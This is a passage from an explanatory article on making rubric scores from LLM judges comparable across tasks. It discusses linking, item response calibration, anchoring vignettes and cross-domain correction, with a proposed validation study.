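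On financial research tasks, both approaches had the same rank correlation with a human ranking of the systems, 0.883. Chen, Sun and colleagues see stronger evidence for their approach in an experiment where they deliberately gave 30% of the prompts the wrong type, which shrank the gap between the best and worst systems from 94.9 to 84.0 percentage points. But a wider gap isn't necessarily more accurate, and showing that the wrong rule matters doesn't show that the right one is better than a uniform rule. Both approaches also used criteria specific to each prompt, so the study is evidence that a uniform scoring rule can work well with such criteria.

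They also tried dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed. On a legal benchmark, this raised agreement with human verdicts from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, without using any human verdicts to choose the criteria. But on one set of financial tasks, the filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria, and the ones it removes may include important requirements that are hard to judge.

### The debate in education

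Teachers have argued about generic and task-specific scoring guides for much longer. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) summarizes a review of 75 studies, which found that rubrics can make marking more reliable if they score qualities separately, are specific to the topic, and come with sample work or training for the markers. This supports specific rubrics only in combination with the other features. According to the review, restricting an open-ended assignment enough to make marking highly reliable can also sacrifice validity. A checklist for condolence letters could likewise reduce validity if it led judges to reject a moving letter that didn't offer help.

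Many teachers still favor generic guides, because students can read them before starting an assignment without seeing the answers. They hope students will learn what good reasoning or clear organization looks like and apply those standards to the next assignment. Findings about reliability don't show whether students learn this way. The possible benefit is largely irrelevant to a benchmark, because the model being tested doesn't see the rubric. It may matter more to a developer who trains a model on rubric scores and wants it to learn habits that carry over to new prompts.

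### Keeping the dimensions but redefining them

PRBench combines the two approaches by sorting its criteria into categories, some of which law and finance share. "Handling uncertainty" has almost the same definition in both fields. The response should state its assumptions, ask for missing information or present alternative scenarios. The law definition adds that the scenarios should explain how the law applies to different sets of facts. The definitions of accuracy differ more. In finance, accuracy means correct calculations and, in general, compliance with accounting standards, while in law it means finding the rules of the right jurisdiction and stating them correctly.

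There is some sign that the shared categories measure similar things in law and finance. GPT-5 scored highest in both fields for handling uncertainty and for practical usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the top four models overall but did very well at following instructions in both. We would expect these matching strengths if the categories kept their meaning, but they are limited evidence because they come from only a few models, and they don't show whether 60% in law is as good as 60% in finance.

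For ResearchRubrics, experts wrote new criteria for every prompt under six shared categories, including explicit requirements, implicit requirements and use of references. Sharma and colleagues report that implicit requirements and the synthesis of information together account for 45–50% of the failures in a typical task. This may be partly because implicit requirements are one of the two largest categories, so there are more of them to fail. The share of criteria a model fails within each category is a better measure of what it is worst at.

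The experts also marked each criterion as mandatory or optional, giving mandatory ones a weight of at least 4 out of 5. Another way to summarize results would therefore be to report how often responses meet every mandatory criterion. This would be simpler to interpret than an average percentage because it would show how often a response was at least adequate to the expert who wrote its rubric. It would still depend on how much each expert considered mandatory.

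With a mixed design, the completeness score for a condolence letter would depend on the expert's list for that letter, so a judge would have less reason to score warmth instead. The list for a legal memo might still be much more demanding. A standard invariance test could not detect this difference, because it needs the same sub-questions on both tasks. Developers could add the same few criteria to every prompt, such as keeping to a requested length, but these would help link the scores statistically only if they measured the same quality as the other criteria.

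## Putting scores from different tasks on one scale

Educational testers often have to compare scores from exams with different questions, such as this year's and last year's. They do this by *linking*, which means using something the exams share to put their scores on one scale. Memos and letters can share the systems that wrote them, the raters, some criteria, or a set of *anchor responses*, whose quality has already been established by experts. Each link depends on an assumption about the shared part.

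| Shared by both tasks | Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The systems are equally good at both tasks on average, and differ from one another in the same way | One system is much better at legal work than at letters |
| Raters | Each rater is equally strict on both tasks | A lawyer is stricter with memos |
| Criteria | Equally good responses are equally likely to meet each criterion | "Covers exceptions" is harder to meet in a letter |
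| Anchor responses | Anchors at the same level are equally good on both tasks, and raters score them like any other response | The "average" memo is better than the "average" letter |

### Shared systems and shared raters

Suppose three systems average 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 for completeness on memos, and 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6 on letters. A gap of 0.6 on memos corresponds to a gap of 0.4 on letters, so an analyst can convert memo scores as follows:

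letter equivalent = 4.2 + (0.4 / 0.6) × (memo score − 3.0)

The formula converts a memo score of 3.3 to 4.4, which lets the analyst compare a system tested only on memos with one tested only on letters. But it also sets the systems' average memo equal to their average letter. If all three systems really write less complete memos than letters, the conversion removes a difference that a developer might want to find.

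*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses models tested on more than one benchmark to put many benchmarks on one scale of capability and estimate how hard each one is. The method works well if models that are good at one kind of problem tend to be good at others, as Patel and colleagues found for most categories of *GIM*. It is riskier for rubric dimensions, because a model that writes more thorough memos than other models may not write more thorough letters.

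Linking through raters requires the raters to be equally strict on both tasks, though the systems needn't be equally good at both. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges' severity shifted so much that two analysts who linked the Brazilian and English essays through different judges could disagree by up to 1.26 standard deviations. Using several judges would reveal such disagreements, but not a shift that all the judges shared.

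### A tournament combined with a checklist

Comparing responses to the same prompt can rank them finely, but it doesn't put responses to different prompts on a common scale. Rewards learned from preferences have the same limitation. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues at Cohere (2026) tried to solve this problem by using shared criteria to judge how relevant documents are to a search query.

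Their method starts with a tournament within each query, usually among 150 documents. A judge model reads ten documents at a time and gives each a score from −5 to 5. The software keeps only the differences between scores in the same group and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn them into one tournament score per document.

The judge then checks the documents against five yes-or-no criteria, which are the same for every query and meant to become stricter from first to last. The table gives each criterion's estimated difficulty on NanoBEIR, which covers general search, and on BRIGHT, whose queries need more reasoning.

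| Criterion | Discrimination, NanoBEIR | Difficulty, NanoBEIR | Difficulty, BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is on the query's topic | 1.17 | −2.57 | −3.22 |
| Has specific, useful information | 1.05 | −2.00 | −1.83 |
| Discusses the particular detail asked about | 0.94 | −0.25 | 0.70 |
| Directly answers the main question | 1.16 | 0.71 | 1.85 |
| Treats the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 | 2.50 |

Finally, an item response model combines the two kinds of judgment:

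P(document meets criterion) = σ(γ(τθ + α − β))

Here θ is the document's tournament score, and γ and β are the criterion's discrimination and difficulty, which are the same for every query in a collection. Each query has its own α, which moves its scores up or down, and its own τ, which stretches or shrinks them. The program fits these values to the judge's yes-or-no answers.

For example, suppose the best document for each of two queries has a tournament score of 3. The first query has τ = 1.5 and α = −3, so its document's calibrated score is 1.5, which gives it a 71% chance of meeting the "directly answers" criterion. The second has τ = 1 and α = −5, so its document's calibrated score is −2, which gives it a 66% chance of being on topic but only a 4% chance of answering the question. Calibration keeps the order within each query and puts the two documents on one scale.

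To test the result, 46 people graded documents without seeing the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 for raw tournament scores and 0.795 after calibration. On NanoBEIR, simply giving every query the same average and spread lowered the correlation between documents' scores and their human grades from 0.641 to 0.515, while calibration raised it to 0.830. The criteria therefore supplied information about how the queries differed.

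The size of the gain may depend on how the people graded. They answered four questions designed to resemble four of the judge's criteria. Schmidt and colleagues also compared their scores with older grades from government assessors, who had followed their own guidelines. Calibration raised the correlation with those grades by only 0.031 for one year's queries, which could be due to chance, and by 0.054 for the next year's.

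All these queries belong to one task, retrieval, so the study doesn't show that shared criteria can put scores from different tasks on one scale. Even within retrieval, the relative difficulty of the criteria changed. The difficulty gap between "on topic" and "directly answers" grew from 3.28 on NanoBEIR to 5.07 on BRIGHT, while the gap between "directly answers" and "in depth" shrank from 3.41 to 0.65. A change of units can't explain both changes, because it would multiply every gap by the same factor. Schmidt and colleagues fitted each collection separately and warn that scores are comparable only within one fit.

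They do report that the criteria carry over between datasets within a collection. On NanoBEIR, parameters estimated without one dataset predicted the judge's answers on it with 60.6% less error than the criteria's average pass rates did. But those pass rates don't account for which document the judge is reading, and the model could still fit τ and α to the new dataset's answers. A stricter test would compare these parameters with ones estimated from the new dataset itself.

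Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a rubric shared across prompts could calibrate chatbot comparisons in the same way. But if a judge were stricter with memos than with letters on all five criteria, every memo prompt would get a lower α. The judge's strictness would then appear in the results as lower memo quality, which is the same identification problem as before.

### Whether equal units have equal meaning

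Developers also average scores across different dimensions, which raises a similar problem. In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored models on empathy, creativity, trustworthiness and resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fitted a separate many-facet Rasch model to each dimension, then averaged empathy and creativity into a "Peer" score and the other two into a "Dignity" score.

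To justify the averages, Wang, Huang and colleagues appeal to *common-person equating*, in which the same people take two tests. In their study, the same models answered the same questions, and the same two judges scored every answer on all four dimensions. In each Rasch model, they also set the average judge severity, question difficulty and rubric item difficulty to zero. They conclude that the four scales share an origin and a unit, so no further linking is needed.

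The zero point may not be comparable across dimensions because each dimension has its own rubric items. If someone replaced the creativity items with ones that were all two logits harder, the model would still set their average difficulty to zero, so every system's creativity score would fall by two logits even though its answers hadn't changed. The judges could also be stricter about creativity than about empathy, and setting their average severity to zero on both dimensions would hide that difference.

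Common-person equating also requires both tests to measure the same ability. If students average 60 on one algebra test and 70 on another, the first was probably harder, but if they average 60 in algebra and 70 in French, they may just be better at French. Wang, Huang and colleagues report correlations of about −0.5 between several pairs of dimensions. The pairs they average are more closely related, but the negative correlations are evidence against a single scale for all four dimensions.

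Putting scores in a shared unit wouldn't be enough to make them comparable. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of meeting an item by about 2.7 on any dimension, but a logit of empathy isn't necessarily the same amount of quality as a logit of creativity, or worth as much to a user. The same real difference also looks smaller in logits when the verdicts are noisier.

The published scores also suggest a problem with the estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Peer score of 12.1 logits implies that it would meet an item of average difficulty more than 99.99% of the time, but it met 79% of the Peer items. One likely reason is that the program estimates a separate quality for every answer. An answer that meets every item has no finite best estimate, so the estimate it gets depends heavily on the program's settings. If more answers meet every item on one dimension, that dimension will have more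 influence on the average.

A developer can still average empathy and creativity as a formative total, but equating can't justify the weights.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a method for cases where people use the same scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state but also the highest rate of self-reported illness, while Bihar, with much worse medical care, had one of the lowest rates. People in Kerala apparently called themselves ill more readily.

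*Anchoring vignettes* are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. One survey asks how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from 1 (none) to 5 (unlimited). In one of its five vignettes, Jane lacks clean drinking water. An opposition party has promised to help, but she thinks voting for it is pointless because the government is certain to win.

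Two respondents may each rate their own say at 3, while the first rates Jane's at 2 and the second rates hers at 4. The first claims more say than Jane and the second claims less, though their self-ratings match. Since Jane's situation is the same for both, the difference in their ratings of her shows how each person uses the scale. A researcher can then replace each self-rating with its position relative to that person's ratings of the vignettes.

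The method makes two assumptions. *Response consistency* means people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. King and colleagues note that it would fail if people who felt inferior to the imaginary characters set themselves a higher bar for "a lot of say". *Vignette equivalence* means everyone understands a vignette the same way, apart from random error. It would fail if some people thought the question was about influence through elections and others through personal connections.

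Researchers can partly test equivalence by checking whether people rank the vignettes in the intended order. King and colleagues report that their data support the order of the five vignettes. But this test can miss a uniform difference, because a group that saw every character as having slightly less say than other groups did would still rank them correctly. To test response consistency, researchers need an outside measure. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, mentions medical tests and public voting records. If corrected self-ratings of health match medical tests no better than the original ratings do, at least one assumption has probably failed. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* develops further methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

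With rubrics, anchor responses can play the part of the vignettes. Suppose a judge gives the following completeness scores:

| | Weak anchor | Middle anchor | Strong anchor | New response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Letter | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The new memo is more complete relative to its anchors, even though the new letter has the higher score. The memo scores between the middle and strong anchors for memos, while the letter scores the same as the middle anchor for letters.

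Anchors are harder to make equivalent across tasks than in a survey. Survey respondents can all read the same description of Jane, but a memo anchor and a letter anchor have to be different texts. Experts must decide, for instance, whether a memo that skips a minor exception is as complete as a letter that offers no help. The method still requires that judgment, but only for a small number of responses, which the experts can discuss at length.

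*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) already uses anchors with model judges, defining the two ends of a scale with benchmark answers known to be right or wrong. The judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32 when they couldn't see the correct answer, and 4.90 and 1.60 when they could. The researchers used the second pair of ratings to define the scale because it separated the anchors better, but the judges rated the experimental answers without seeing the correct one. This seems to violate response consistency. On a linear scale from 1.60 to 4.90, the average right answer rated without seeing the correct one would be only 70% of the way to the top.

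*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a looser use of anchors, in which the judge's prompt includes one scored response, usually from the same category. This example may make a judge more consistent within a category, but because a model assigned its score, it can't correct a model that is too strict with the whole category.

An analyst can instead rescale a judge's scores afterwards using human-rated examples, called anchors. Mukherjee and colleagues found this unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors. Putting the same examples in the judge's prompt worked better.

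### Using a correction from another task

Collecting human ratings for every task is expensive, so a developer might correct a judge's scores on one task and reuse the correction on others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 judges in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct. Such scores are easy to check, because about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 should be correct in every domain.

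They compared two main kinds of correction. *Temperature scaling* divides a judge's log odds by a constant, which moves all its probabilities toward or away from 0.5. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant, which can make the judge more lenient or more severe overall. For example, a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.75. Then subtracting 1.5 from the log odds lowers it to 0.40. That shift might suit a domain where most answers are wrong, but not one where most are right.

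The table covers eight small judges and 448 combinations of judge, original domain and new domain. It gives the share of combinations in which the corrected probabilities were less accurate than the uncorrected ones, with 95% intervals.

| Correction | Fitted on another domain | Fitted on 16 answers from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% (2 to 26) | 9% (0 to 24) |
| Platt scaling | 34% (18 to 48) | 12% (0 to 31) |

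The 34% and 9% figures in the abstract differ in both the kind of correction and the source of the labels, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the labels alone. When the kind of correction stays the same, local labels make a large difference for Platt scaling but little for temperature scaling. A judge's general overconfidence apparently carries over between domains better than its leniency does, so the problem is mostly with what factor models call the intercept.

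These eight judges were poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. On average, they gave the correct answer a higher probability only about 61% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier judge in the study, Platt corrections from other domains made the probabilities worse on average, while corrections fitted to 16 answers from the target domain improved them in every domain. This result comes from only one judge, but it suggests that a correction from another domain can be worse than none when the judge is already fairly good.

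A developer can't easily predict which corrections will fail. The difference in accuracy between two domains correlated only weakly with the harm (0.25, interval −0.09 to 0.55), and even more weakly when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee accurate probabilities in a new domain without labels from it or further assumptions. Suppose a judge gives every answer in the new domain a 0.6. The scores are the same whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct, so any corrected value must be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of those cases.

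*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a new correction for each task. Its system, RULERS, first turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. A judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text, and the software checks that evidence. RULERS then uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human scale, partly by matching the distribution of human scores.

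The next table shows how closely GPT-4o-mini's scores agree with people's, using a version of kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones. The middle column shows how much the human-scored examples help without the checklist.

| Texts | One direct score | Direct score, corrected | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
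| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Correcting the direct scores helped on all four tasks. The rest of RULERS added a lot on both sets of essays, but its gains on the other two tasks were within the margin of error.

RULERS brings a judge's scores closer to human scores on the same task, but it doesn't make scores comparable across tasks. If people grade memos more harshly than letters, a judge calibrated to the human scores for each task will reproduce that difference. Hong and colleagues don't claim that RULERS makes tasks comparable, and they say that a new setting needs both a new checklist and a new correction.

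### A study that could settle the question

A single study could use several links, so that each helps to check the others. For example, ten systems could each answer 30 prompts for each of five dissimilar tasks, such as legal memos, bug fixes, condolence letters, news summaries and travel plans. The same people and model judges would score all 1,500 responses with one fixed rubric. Using model judges makes it practical to have every judge score every response. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, every judge scored every Brazilian essay three times.

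Each dimension would need at least three sub-questions, and preferably four. With three, the factor model has as many parameters as there are variances and covariances to fit within each task, so it would fit perfectly even if the sub-questions measured different qualities. Adding a fourth makes it possible to test whether they measure the same one.

Anchor responses, written to known quality levels, would show whether a judge is harsher on one task than another by the same amount on every sub-question. Experts could write complete responses, then delete parts to produce 50 anchors at each of three levels for every task. A second group of experts would check that the levels match across tasks, without seeing any scores. If the random error in scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, researchers could use the 150 anchors per task to estimate the difference in severity between two tasks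 to within about 0.14 points. They could decide in advance that differences below 0.25 points don't matter, and treat two tasks as equivalent only if the whole interval around the estimated difference is within that limit.

Raters shouldn't know which responses are anchors or see earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier score in the prompt can influence the judge's own score. Some anchors should also have a warmer version with the same information, to test whether warmth affects completeness scores.

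| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Equal loadings and intercepts, equal anchor scores, and no effect of warmth | Evidence that average scores are comparable across these tasks |
| Equal loadings and intercepts, but all memo anchors score lower by the same amount | Raters are stricter with memos, and a constant can correct this |
| The gap between weak and strong anchors is smaller for letters | A point means a different amount of completeness on each task |
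| Extra warmth raises completeness scores for letters but not for memos | The score measures something different on letters |
| The model judges show one of these problems but the people don't | The rubric can carry over, but these judges don't apply it consistently |

The human ratings would be the hardest part. Scoring 1,500 responses and 750 anchors at five minutes each would take one person almost 190 hours, not counting the warmer versions. And few people can judge both a legal memo and a bug fix. Raters could receive expert notes on what each prompt requires, but the notes would then provide some of the guidance that the rubric is supposed to provide. Giving the notes to only half the raters would show how much the scores depend on them.

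The experts might also disagree about which letters are as complete as which memos. If they still disagreed after discussing clear examples, the anchors would have no known quality to compare with the scores. That would be evidence against a common scale of completeness, because even experts could not say what equal completeness means for a memo and a letter.
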